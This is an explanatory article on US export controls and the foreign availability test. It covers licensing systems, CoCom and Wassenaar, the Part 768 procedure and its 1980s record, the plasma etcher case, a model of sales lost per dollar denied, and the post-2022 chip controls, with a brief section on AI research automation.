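# Foreign availability and the cost of unilateral technology controls

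## Export controls and what makes one unilateral

An export control bars sellers from sending certain products, or the knowledge of how to make them, to buyers abroad without government permission. In US rules, foreign availability means that buyers can get a comparable item from non-US sources in quantities that make the US control ineffective. The first comprehensive peacetime statute on US exports, passed in 1949, had no provision on foreign availability. The United States was then the leading supplier of many goods, and in some sectors the only one. Other countries built up their industries over the next two decades, and by 1969 Congress had begun to require the President to consider whether an item was for sale elsewhere before restricting it (Casey, *Export Controls—International Coordination*, Congressional Research Service, 2023).

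The permission is a licence, which a firm must hold before it ships. For most goods with civilian uses, the firm applies to the Commerce Department. Officials there have nine days to grant, refuse or return the application, ask for more information, or refer the case to the Departments of State, Defense or Energy. Those departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and can appeal if they disagree with the result. The whole process should end within 90 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, updated in 2020. In 2025 it took 62 days on average, over about 30,500 applications, according to the *Annual Report to Congress* of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the system. Criminal penalties for each violation go up to a $1 million fine, 20 years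 in prison, or both.

The reason for licensing missile sales is clear, but dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications, are harder cases. A fast computer, for example, can forecast the weather or simulate a warhead. The Western policy of restricting such items dates from the early Cold War. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a report by a panel of the US National Academies, traces it to a military decision. NATO could not match the Soviet bloc in troops and conventional weapons, so it chose to rely on better technology. Its members then had to keep that technology from the Soviet bloc, including the part that ordinary firms sold for civilian use. Later controls also aimed to limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

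The most common reason for a control is to deny a buyer something, but Casey identifies two others. A government may want to keep its own firms out of a trade regardless of who else takes part, as when the United States barred sales of voice-print analyzers to governments that imprison dissidents. Or it may want to show disapproval of another state's conduct by accepting an economic loss. A rival supplier can defeat a control meant to deny a buyer something. It does much less damage to the other two aims, since a country can still keep its firms out of the trade, or make a protest, when the buyer goes elsewhere.

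### The two US systems

The United States runs two main licensing systems. The State Department licenses arms under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Its rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), control the items on the US Munitions List. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*, the ITAR cover manufacture, re-export, temporary import and brokering as well as exports. The rules also apply to defense services and technical data.

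The Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods and some military items, now under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the items it controls are listed on the Commerce Control List. The list's ten categories run from nuclear materials through electronics and computers to propulsion systems and space vehicles. Each entry has a classification number and a stated reason for control.

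Under the ITAR, the need for a licence depends on what the article is. Nearly everything on the Munitions List needs one, with a limited exemption for Canada and treaty arrangements for approved users in Britain and Australia. Under the EAR, it can also depend on the destination, the user and the use, so a firm may be free to send an item to one country but need a licence to send it to another. Nearly all goods of US origin are subject to the EAR, including those not on their list, and officials can refuse the export of an unlisted product if it is going to a military user or to an organisation known to work on weapons proliferation.

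The State Department's system is the more burdensome of the two for businesses. A firm that makes anything on the Munitions List must register with the department and pay a yearly fee, even if it never exports. The government must notify Congress of large sales, normally at least 30 days before it issues the licence, and Congress can pass legislation to stop them. Which list a product is on can therefore matter a lot. Firms that are unsure can ask the State Department for a ruling, and sometimes Congress decides, as it did for commercial satellites, which moved to the Munitions List in 1999.

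### Deemed exports and re-exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the regulations call a deemed export. *Deemed Export*, a staff guide from the New Mexico Consortium, a research organisation, gives the example of an engineer in the United States who shares infrared camera technology with a Chinese colleague there. The engineer may need the same licence that a transfer to China would require.

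The rule does not apply to permanent residents, and it requires a licence only where an export to the person's home country would require one. It comes up mostly in hiring, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a re-export as a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. Suppose a German company buys a controlled American sensor and later sells it to a company in India. The German company may need the US government's permission for that sale, even though both companies are foreign and the sensor has already left the United States. A similar rule applies to sharing technology with foreign employees. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*, a firm in country A receives US technology and wants to share it with an employee from country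 B. The firm must first get any licence that a transfer to country B would require.

American re-export rules were unilateral. The National Academies panel found in 1991 that no other member of the Western control group required re-export authorization, and it judged this a serious disadvantage for US economic interests. A foreign manufacturer that bought an American part took on a continuing duty to the US government, which it could avoid by buying a French or Japanese part.

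### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to agree on what they would withhold from the Soviet bloc and, soon afterwards, from China. It was not based on a treaty, and the US government did not publicly admit that it existed until 1953. By 1991 its 17 members were Japan, Australia and nearly all of NATO.

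CoCom kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods, which its members reviewed on a four-year cycle. Members decided by consensus what the lists contained and which countries they targeted. Individual sales of the more sensitive industrial goods to those countries also required consensus, so a government that wanted to let one of its firms make such a sale had to bring the case to the committee, where any other member could block it.

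CoCom could bind only its members. By the end of the 1980s, newly industrializing countries were increasingly able to make goods on its control lists, and the National Academies panel saw two ways to respond. CoCom could drop every item that non-members also made, or it could get non-members to cooperate with its controls. Its members tried the second approach by negotiating with non-members over import certificates, re-exports and enforcement, though some members were reluctant to press these countries.

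CoCom ended on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 founding states, including Russia. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page now lists 42 participating states, and China is not among them. Participating states agree on a munitions list and a dual-use list, apply national controls to the items on each, and report certain sales and refusals to one another. Each state alone decides whether to allow a given sale. Fergusson (2009) notes in *The Export Administration Act* that members lack the authority CoCom members had to block each other's transactions.

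Adding items to the common list, however, still requires consensus, so a single member can keep a new item off it, even though it cannot prevent another member's sale. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that a Russian veto held up several additions, and that a growing number of states, along with the European Union, adopted the blocked controls anyway. SIPRI names quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) among the technologies whose controls passed from Wassenaar discussions into national and EU rules. The EU did something similar again in September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), its updated list combined formal Wassenaar decisions with further commitments that EU members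 had accepted there.

The United States has encouraged this kind of partial agreement. In September 2024 the Commerce Department created an exception that lets exporters send certain emerging technologies without an individual licence to countries with equivalent controls. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted eleven countries that had adopted or announced such controls: Japan, Australia and nine in Europe.

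### Unilateral and multilateral controls

An export control is unilateral when one country imposes it and other capable suppliers do not match it, and multilateral when the main supplier countries agree to apply it together. This is an older and plainer sense of "multilateral" than the one specialists now often use, but it is more useful for the question of foreign availability. Those specialists use "multilateral" only for groups that any qualifying state can join, such as Wassenaar, and call closed groups "plurilateral". By that usage CoCom was not multilateral, despite its name.

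Whether a control is unilateral depends on whether countries outside it are capable of making the product. If only one country can make it, that country can withhold it without anyone's help, which was roughly the American position in some industries in the late 1940s. Even an agreement among 42 states leaves a gap if a forty-third makes the product and is willing to sell it. A control's status can also change, since allies may adopt it a few months later or a new producer may appear in a country outside the agreement.

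The national security controls in the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) follow a multilateral list, although the United States decides for itself which countries to apply them to. The controls for antiterrorism, regional stability and crime control are unilateral. In its report for fiscal 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged a lack of alignment with partner countries, especially on semiconductor manufacturing equipment.

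The trouble with a unilateral control is that the buyer may be able to get the same technology elsewhere. If the US government refuses an American firm a licence to export a machine, and a foreign firm makes a comparable one, the buyer can order from the foreign firm. The American firm then loses the sale to a competitor, and the buyer still gets the machine.

In practice, foreign substitutes are usually imperfect. The foreign machine may be worse, more expensive or slower to arrive. Casey calls controls in such cases less effective rather than ineffective, because removing one supplier can still raise the price the buyer pays. Congress was similarly cautious in 2018, when it wrote in section 4811 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code that multilateral controls are "most effective", while unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective" in keeping those items from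 users. The same section allows unilateral controls to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests. US law has a separate test, with four criteria, for deciding when foreign supply is good enough to defeat a control.

### AI research automation

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems, with humans doing a shrinking share of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into four activities: generating and ranking research ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code and assembling the data), running the experiments, and analyzing the results. Automation can range from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out every step. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a similar scale from the AI company Anthropic. It starts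 before 2023, when humans wrote all the code, and moves through chatbots and coding agents to the present, when agents hand work to other agents. In the final stage, agents design and train their own successors with little or no human work. This is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, but many people use the phrase more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies it to any process in which AI helps with the research that produces better AI, which then helps more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, evidently meant the looser sense when he said in 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026).

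An export control restricts transfers to foreigners, whereas a legal limit on AI research automation would restrict what a company does at home, on its own computers and with its own staff, even if the resulting model never left the building. Under section 4812 of the same title of the U.S. Code, the President controls exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, as well as Americans' activities related to a short list of subjects: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Training a better model for a company's own use is not on the list. The deemed export rule is the part of export law that comes closest to regulating work inside an AI laboratory, but it governs which employees may see controlled technology, not how much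 of the research a machine may do.

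## The foreign availability test and how often it has removed a control

The 1969 law required the President only to consider foreign supply, so officials could control an item even after finding that other countries sold it. In June 1977 the U.S. Congress amended that law through *Public Law 95-52*, in a section on national security controls and foreign availability. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), the President could no longer control an item that was freely available from other countries unless he determined that national security required it. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress, and in 1987 it examined how the Commerce Department was applying the rule.

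### The statutes since 1979

*The Export Administration Act of 1979* set out the rule in more detail. Under Section 4(c), the President could not impose a foreign policy or national security control if foreign sellers offered comparable goods without restriction and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. He could make an exception only if he had adequate evidence that going without the control would harm foreign policy or national security. Section 5(f) required the Secretary of Commerce to keep foreign supply under review. Once the Secretary found that a country on the government's list of adversaries could get an item elsewhere, the Commerce Department could no longer require a licence for it on national security grounds, unless the President decided otherwise.

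Congress preferred ending foreign availability to lifting controls. In the Act's opening findings, it called foreign availability a "fundamental concern" that the government should eliminate whenever possible, by negotiation or other means. If a Swedish firm sold the same machine as an American one, the government's first aim was to persuade Sweden to control it too, and dropping the American control was the fallback.

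Even advocates of tighter controls accepted the basic principle. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* that American firms gave up little in sales and that controls saved money by holding down defense costs. But it conceded that further control of a truly comparable item "serves no purpose" when the foreign supply cannot be eliminated. That still left plenty of room to argue about which items were comparable.

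Congress took up foreign availability again in the Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985, largely because it wanted fewer products controlled. It turned Commerce's foreign availability division, created in 1983, into a full office and ordered the department to write regulations for its findings. It also gave the department 90 days to answer claims from technical advisory committees, which are panels of industry and government experts.

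Amendments after the GAO report were stricter. If the Commerce Department missed its deadline for answering an exporter's claim, it lost the power to require a licence for the item. National security controls that the United States maintained unilaterally now expired after six months unless the department renewed them. It could keep renewing a control if the Secretary had found that there was no foreign availability. Otherwise, it could renew the control only if the President was negotiating with other countries to get them to adopt it, and then only twice, for six months each time. A unilateral control on a product that foreign firms also sold could therefore last 18 months at most.

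The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed nearly all of this, including sections 4(c) and 5(f). Congress replaced them with a policy statement, in section 4811 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective. Congress also required officials to keep evaluating how controls affect American technological leadership. Under the old Act, a finding of foreign availability removed the department's power to require a licence, but the policy statement contains no test for an exporter to pass and no date on which a control lapses.

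Congress wrote a more specific duty for new technologies. *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, section 4817 of the same title, requires officials to consider a technology's development in foreign countries, and the effect a control may have on its development in the United States, before they control it. Here too, officials may go ahead with the control once they have considered foreign supply. In this respect the statute is closer to the 1969 law than to the 1979 law.

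### The present force of Part 768

The test survives in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations as Part 768, which still lists the 1979 Act as its authority. Part 768 remains in force because of a transition clause in 50 U.S.C. § 4826. Rules issued under the old Act and in effect on 13 August 2018 continue until officials modify or revoke them.

Part 768 therefore has the force of law, but the Commerce Department can now change or revoke the procedure by issuing a new rule. Before the repeal, the statute required the test, so only Congress could have abolished it. The regulation also keeps the old deadlines for exporters' claims but not the penalty Congress had attached to them, so an exporter whose claim goes unanswered no longer gets decontrol automatically.

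Officials have not kept the text up to date. In May 2026 it still provided for consultations with "the former COCOM regime", which closed in 1994, and its list of controlled countries still included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now members of NATO. A supplement for listing products that qualify for faster licensing was empty. The bureau still invites claims, however. Its web page *Foreign Availability Assessments* describes the program as a way to involve businesses directly in deciding the right level of control and to free them from licensing where controls no longer work.

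### Filing a claim

Part 768 separates controlled countries, which include China, Russia, Cuba, North Korea and Vietnam, from all others. Someone who wants a control lifted must identify which countries can get the item elsewhere. An assessment can start in four ways.

| Who starts it | What it can achieve | Countries it can cover | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any firm, association or other party | Decontrol of the item | Any | Finding within 4 months, published within 5 |
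| A firm that has been refused a licence | Approval of the refused sale | Any | Firm files within 90 days of refusal; finding within 4 months |
| A technical advisory committee | Decontrol of the item | Controlled countries only | Finding within 90 days |
| The Secretary of Commerce | Decontrol of the item | Any | None |

A claim should give the foreign product's name, maker and model number, and compare its performance with that of the American item. It should also estimate how many the maker produces and explain how far the product relies on American technology or parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts evidence such as catalogues, operating manuals, trade press articles, photographs, sales receipts and eyewitness accounts of the product in use. An exhibit at a foreign trade fair can help show that a product is for sale. The bureau warns that a single piece of evidence is usually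 not enough to meet a criterion.

The 1979 Act's rules on proof favored the exporter. The Secretary had to accept an applicant's written claims if reasonable evidence supported them, unless reliable evidence, such as a physical examination or intelligence information, contradicted them. Part 768 still uses both terms, defining reasonable evidence as relevant and credible, and reliable evidence as relevant, credible and dependable. But the regulation does not repeat the presumption in the exporter's favor, and officials now weigh both kinds of evidence together.

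Officials first decide whether a claim has enough support to justify an assessment. If not, they return it with their reasons, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance*. Otherwise, they publish a notice and ask the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for information. The four-month period starts only then. Under the old Act, it started when the department received the claim, so the regulation gives officials somewhat longer.

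### The four criteria

A claim must meet all four criteria. The first is that the item is "available in fact" to the country in question, meaning the country makes it or can get it from a third country. A foreign product does not ordinarily count if the buyer could get it only under a licence from a government that cooperates with the United States on export controls. But a government might control an item on paper and allow its export in practice, so the 1979 Act counted supply from a state with ineffective controls as available to adversary countries. The fact that a state had put an item on its control list was not enough to prove that its controls worked.

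The item must also come from a non-US source, defined as a person outside US jurisdiction. Claimants are asked about American parts because a foreign machine that contains enough of them may need a US licence, in which case the US government already has some power over the sale.

The third criterion, sufficient quantity, depends on the purpose of the control. It generally means the amount that would make the control ineffective. For a controlled country, it means the amount that meets the country's military needs, so that American exports would not significantly increase its military potential. A small foreign producer could therefore satisfy this criterion even if it could supply only a fraction of the civilian market.

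Comparable quality is the criterion with the most room for judgment. The foreign item must have the characteristics that the Commerce Control List specifies for the American one. It must also be similar to it in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability, service life, and anything else that bears on the reason for the control. Its performance must reach the level at which the control begins, but need not equal that of the best American model. A machine that reaches this level but breaks down every week would probably fail the test. The 1979 Act also allowed the Secretary to consider cost, the supply of spare parts, and the quality of what a machine produced.

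### Decontrol or override

If the Secretary finds foreign availability to countries outside the controlled group, the department removes the licence requirement for the countries the finding covers. A finding for a controlled country takes longer to act on, because the United States has usually agreed with its allies to control such items and the State Department must first propose the change to them. Part 768 allows up to four months for this step. When the department decontrols an item, it must also decontrol less advanced versions.

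A firm that has been refused a single licence gets less from a favorable finding. It can make the sale in the quantity it applied for, but the item stays on the list. The Secretary must still refuse the licence if the sale would itself supply enough of the item to defeat the control.

Under the national security override, the President can keep a control despite a finding of foreign availability by deciding that national security would be harmed without the control. In a case that began with an exporter's claim, the head of any agency can recommend an override. The department must then publish the finding, the President's decision, the reasons for it, and an estimate of its economic impact. Exporters cannot appeal an override, but they can appeal if the Secretary finds no foreign availability.

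An override has a time limit because its purpose is to allow for negotiation. The government must try to persuade the countries that supply the item to stop. It has six months, and the President can add up to 12 more by certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. After that, the department can keep the control only to the extent that the talks have succeeded. If the foreign supply continues, the department must remove the licence requirement, even if the President still believes the exports are dangerous.

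### The record in the 1980s

GAO found that the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments and completed nine by the end of July 1987. Two of the nine led to decontrol because of foreign availability, one for automatic wafer saws, which cut silicon wafers into separate chips, and one for a type of infrared laser detector. In three others, including one about floppy disks, officials reinterpreted existing rules and decided exporters did not need a licence. They found no foreign availability in the remaining four, which included hard disk drives and aerial film.

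The nine cases took 16 months on average, and one took 28. The department's standard for exporters' claims was 90 days. Of the 26 cases still in progress, one had been open for almost four years.

Some of the delay came from the difficulty of the work. Commerce needed details of foreign products that their makers regarded as trade secrets, and in May 1987 its Office of Foreign Availability had only 19 of its 26 authorized staff. Gathering the evidence and writing a first draft took a median of seven months.

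The other main cause was disagreement with the Defense Department. The law required Commerce to consult Defense but not to get its consent. GAO concluded that Commerce was still reluctant to publish findings that Defense disputed, though Commerce denied this. The pattern of cases supports GAO's view. Officials in the foreign availability office told the auditors that Defense often disputed drafts that found foreign availability and had never opposed one that did not. Ten cases were awaiting a decision after Defense had replied, and all ten drafts had found foreign availability. Five had reached that stage only since May, but one had waited more than three years and two others more than two. The departments also disagreed about how to share evidence. Commerce offered to let Defense officials read the files at Commerce's offices, but Defense said it lacked the staff for that and wanted photocopies.

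The wafer saws were the first product that the program decontrolled. Commerce published its finding on 8 July 1986, and six days later announced that exporters no longer needed a licence for sales outside the Soviet bloc. Licence-free sales to the bloc required CoCom's agreement. Because Commerce and Defense disagreed, clearing the cables that instructed the American delegation to ask for it took two months. Exporters could not sell the saws to the bloc without a licence until 18 March 1987.

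Defense asked for a national security override in four cases, and the President declined in three: jig grinders (precision machine tools), wire bonders (machines that attach the fine wires in a chip package) and 16-bit microcomputers. In a memorandum of 29 June 1987, the White House told Commerce to begin decontrol. Defense still delayed decontrol for almost six months. It produced new information which it said disproved the foreign availability of wire bonders, and Commerce did not lift the licence requirement for any of them until December, and then only for certain models and for sales outside the Soviet bloc.

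Decontrols came faster toward the end of 1987. Between September and early January, Commerce lifted controls, at least in part, on wire bonders, jig grinders, some ship propellers and a chemical. This brought the total to six products in about five years, including the wafer saws and laser detectors. GAO did not judge whether Commerce's findings were correct, so its figures measure only how often the procedure led to decontrol.

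Exporters had been slow to use the program. Only ten of the 35 assessments came from industry claims, and seven of those began after March 1987, when the wafer saw case ended. Company officials told GAO that firms would not use the program much unless it led to decontrols.

These numbers probably understate the influence of foreign supply on the control list. Commerce had also begun 38 less formal reviews of foreign availability for its yearly revision of the list, where it was one factor among many. Some products came off the list by other routes. CoCom decontrolled the 16-bit microcomputers in October 1987 as part of a broader review of computers, before Commerce had published any finding on them.

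### Plasma etchers, 2014 to 2023

The bureau's guidance refers exporters to a more recent case about anisotropic plasma etchers, machines that use ionized gas to carve circuit patterns into silicon wafers. They cut mainly in one direction, which gives the patterns steep walls. Chips made with these machines go into mobile phone networks and military radars. The United States controlled the etchers because they were on the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list, but China, which is not a member, had begun to make its own.

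In July 2014 SEMI, a trade association for the semiconductor equipment industry, filed a claim that such etching machines were available in China. The bureau opened an assessment on 8 September and announced its result five months later in the Federal Register (2015). The first two criteria were simple to assess because a Chinese company was making the etchers in China. To judge their quality, American officials visited the producer and a Chinese chip factory that was using a Chinese etcher. The producer's equipment met the specifications in the control list. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security found that all four criteria were met, including sufficient quantity, though the notice gives no production figures.

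The finding did not lift the control immediately. The bureau gave the State Department a proposal to remove the etchers from the Wassenaar list, which required the other members' consent. In May 2015 it took a smaller step without waiting for that consent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the etchers, and the software and technology for producing them, eligible for a licence exception for sales to civilian users. An American firm could then sell an etcher to a civilian Chinese chip factory without an individual licence, but sales to the military still needed one. The bureau later described the etchers as "decontrolled in 2015", although the May rule did not take them off the list.

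The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* put etching machines back on the list in October 2023 under the same entry number, but the new entry covers more advanced equipment. Some of it removes material with atomic precision, and some can etch sideways, taking away one material while leaving another almost untouched. Makers of the newest transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel, need both. The bureau stated that the atomically precise equipment was available only from Wassenaar members. It had also removed an earlier control on machines that deposit thin films on wafers, because of technological progress and foreign availability, and in 2023 it reused that entry for the deposition machines that make advanced chips.

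The 2023 rule was therefore consistent with the 2015 finding. China had shown that it could make etchers at the level of the old control, and the bureau set the new control above that level. A finding of foreign availability applies to a certain standard of performance, so in a fast-moving industry the government can stop controlling one generation of machines and still control the next.

Even so, the bureau's statement about Wassenaar members would not by itself defeat a claim under Part 768. An item is available to China if China can buy it from a third country, and Japan and the Netherlands are both Wassenaar members with large chip equipment industries. The test is whether those governments restrict the sale. The new items were not on the Wassenaar list at the time, and the bureau said it was acting in anticipation of their adoption there. Several companies objected that Congress preferred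 multilateral controls and that the bureau should have secured agreement first. The bureau replied that the 2018 Act allows the government to act before an agreement when national security requires it. Under the amended 1979 Act, any unilateral part of the new controls would have expired after six months unless the Secretary had found no foreign availability or the President was negotiating for other countries to adopt it. Negotiations alone could have kept it in force for 18 months at most.

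Foreign availability still has some effect on individual licences. For certain exports to chip equipment makers and chip factories in China, the 2023 rule replaced a general presumption of denial with a presumption of approval where a foreign product outside US jurisdiction performs the same function. The exporter does not have to show that the foreign supply is sufficient for China's military needs, as it would under Part 768. But if it succeeds, the control remains, and it must apply again when its licence expires. The bureau went further with basic items that are not on the Commerce Control List. It recognized that these were available from multiple sources and dropped the licence requirement for their use in making chip equipment.

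### What the test does not cover

Part 768 applies only to national security controls, and many items are controlled for more than one reason. The equipment that the bureau added in 2023 is also controlled for regional stability and antiterrorism. If an exporter proved foreign availability for one of the new etchers, the national security control would end, but the exporter would still need a licence for China under the regional stability control. The department can consider the finding when it reviews the other controls, but it does not have to remove them.

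The test is also part of the Commerce Department's regulations, so it does not apply to items on the US Munitions List. When Congress moved commercial satellites to that list in 1999, their makers could no longer use the test.

Encryption took the opposite path to the same result. Until 1996 many encryption products were on the Munitions List, which the test did not cover. On 15 November of that year President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved to the Commerce Control List. Ordinarily, a software company could then have filed a claim that foreign firms sold comparable products. The quantity criterion should have been easy to meet, since anyone with one copy of a program can make more.

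The same order prevented such claims by exempting encryption from the foreign availability rules. The reason, given in a note in the U.S. Code, was that the government could not discuss the foreign availability of these products in public or in court without revealing classified information. This is plausible, because to say whether a foreign product was as good as an American one, officials might have had to reveal which codes the intelligence agencies could break. But the exemption also left exporters with no way to test the government's judgment.

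The exemption was much more convenient for the government than a national security override. To override a finding on encryption, the President would have had to admit that comparable foreign products existed, publish an estimate of what the control cost American firms, and then persuade the foreign suppliers to stop within 18 months. The exemption required none of this, had no expiry date, and was still in Part 768 in May 2026.

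## How a unilateral control loses effect and what it costs

Officials applying the foreign availability test measure foreign supply at a single moment, but a control can cause that supply to grow. When a foreign firm takes over a sale the US government has blocked, it earns money for its next product and gains experience making the current one, so the gap in quality narrows. Buyers who have lost one American supplier worry about losing others and redesign their products to use fewer American parts. The American firm has less revenue to spend on the research that gave it the lead.

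Opponents of export controls often make some version of this argument. Each step is plausible but uncertain. The damage depends mostly on how much of the blocked trade foreign sellers take over, and how quickly.

### The replacement model

Suppose a control stops US firms from making sales worth Q a year, and foreign sellers replace a fraction f of them. Buyers then go without goods worth (1 − f)Q, which is all that the control denies them. But US firms lose the full Q, because a refused sale is lost to them whether or not someone else makes it. Each dollar of goods denied therefore costs the following amount in US sales:

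Q / ((1 − f)Q) = 1 / (1 − f)

If foreign sellers replace half of the refused sales (f = 0.5), each dollar denied costs US firms two dollars in lost sales. If they replace nine tenths (f = 0.9), it costs ten. As f increases, this cost rises slowly at first and then steeply. When f is 1, US firms lose their sales and the control denies nothing.

In practice f usually changes over time. Suppose Q is $10 billion a year, and f starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.2 each year.

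| Year | f | US sales lost | Goods denied | Sales lost per dollar denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | $10bn | $9bn | $1.11 |
| 2 | 0.3 | $10bn | $7bn | $1.43 |
| 3 | 0.5 | $10bn | $5bn | $2.00 |
| 4 | 0.7 | $10bn | $3bn | $3.33 |
| 5 | 0.9 | $10bn | $1bn | $10.00 |

Over the five years, US firms lose $50 billion in sales and buyers go without $25 billion in goods, an average of two dollars in lost sales for each dollar of goods denied. A government deciding whether to renew the control in year six should pay more attention to the last row than to the average, because the earlier sales cannot be recovered. Lifting the control then is worth less to exporters than lifting it earlier, because some buyers will be used to the foreign product and US firms might win back only part of the $10 billion a year.

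The model is crude. A firm loses less than Q if it can sell the refused goods to someone else, and more if the control also frightens off customers who could still legally buy. The foreign product may also be worse, and f is then better measured by what the goods can do than by what buyers spend. If Chinese firms put 90% of the money they would have spent on American chips into foreign chips that do half as much work per dollar, f is 0.45, and each dollar denied costs about $1.80.

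The model also leaves out the value of denying the goods. Losing ten dollars in sales might be worthwhile if it keeps a dollar's worth of parts out of a nuclear weapon, but losing even $1.11 is too much if the goods are harmless.

For the chip industry, f could be very high if the United States acted alone and cut off everything. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, modelled a complete, one-time break with China and estimated that US firms could lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year. South Korean firms could gain about $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and mainland Chinese firms $9 billion. Those gains total $71 billion, which implies an f of about 0.92 and a cost of about $13 for each dollar denied. Long wants the government to keep chip controls to a minimum, and the modelled break is much wider than any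 control the United States has imposed. Actual controls cover the most advanced products, which are the hardest to replace.

### Design-out

In design-out, a foreign manufacturer removes US parts from a product so that US controls no longer apply to it. US re-export rules give firms a reason to do this even if they have never been denied a part.

The American firms that lose business this way may make products unrelated to the reason for the control. Even if a sensor is the only sensitive part in a machine, a cautious manufacturer may prefer to buy the power supplies and connectors outside the United States too, in case the rules change. Once a manufacturer has paid for a redesign, tested the new parts and trained its engineers on them, it has little reason to return to American suppliers when the control ends. European satellite makers replaced American parts after 1999, and some advertised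 that they had.

In chips, CSIS (2024) described design-out as one of two long-term strategies by which the Chinese government and Chinese companies were building supply chains without US technology. CSIS considered this a more far-reaching consequence of the controls than smuggling or the use of shell companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the US government wanted to keep its own lead and to slow China's efforts to build a self-sufficient chip industry. Design-out conflicts with the second aim, because a Chinese phone maker that switches from an American chip to a Chinese one gives China's chip industry a customer.

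### Quality gaps, slow entry and allied controls

The argument fails at its first step if the foreign product is far worse than the American one. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors. They put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6-fold and calculated that a change in US policy could shrink it to 3.54-fold. They also found that the speed of Nvidia's data centre chips on 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI work, doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, a 23.6-fold gap is about six and a half years of progress, and a 3.54-fold gap is a little over two and a half years.

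A buyer facing the smaller gap can make up for it by installing three or four times as many chips and paying for the extra electricity, but installing 24 times as many is rarely practical. The control can therefore deny the buyer a lot or very little, depending on where officials set the limit.

Foreign entry can also be slow, because a new chip factory takes years to build and needs specialized machines that only a few companies make. This is one reason to control the machines as well as the chips. Without the machines, a rival cannot easily use the revenue from its new customers to catch up. The delay is not permanent, however, as the Chinese plasma etchers showed.

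The third condition, whether allies join, is the one the United States can influence most. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how Chinese firms that could no longer buy American chip technology bought more of ASML's machines. The Dutch government restricted those sales only several years later, after heavy pressure from the United States. Japan, another major producer of chipmaking equipment, also introduced its own controls in 2023.

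By Long's figures, foreign firms would gain $71 billion from a complete break, of which $62 billion would go to firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan. If all of those allies stopped their own firms from taking the business, only the $9 billion gained by Chinese firms would remain, leaving aside firms in other countries. Then f would fall from 0.92 to about 0.12, and each dollar denied would cost US firms about $1.13 instead of $13. This is too optimistic, because Chinese firms would probably expand faster with no foreign competition. The allies would also be giving up $62 billion in new sales, and perhaps some existing ones, which helps explain why the Dutch took so long.

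### The chip controls since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's ability to buy high-end chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced chips. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called it the most expansive export control action in decades. Earlier policy had used a sliding scale, raising the limits as technology advanced while trying to keep the United States some distance ahead. A few weeks before the new rules, the national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, said the country now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

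The rules had less effect on AI chips at first than this suggests. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to Chinese customers without a licence. According to a CSIS report reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025), the bureau judged that these chips were "nearly comparable" for training AI models. So in that first year Nvidia kept much of its Chinese business, and the control denied China relatively little computing power. The bureau closed the gap in October 2023 by extending the rules to many more chips and to more manufacturing equipment.

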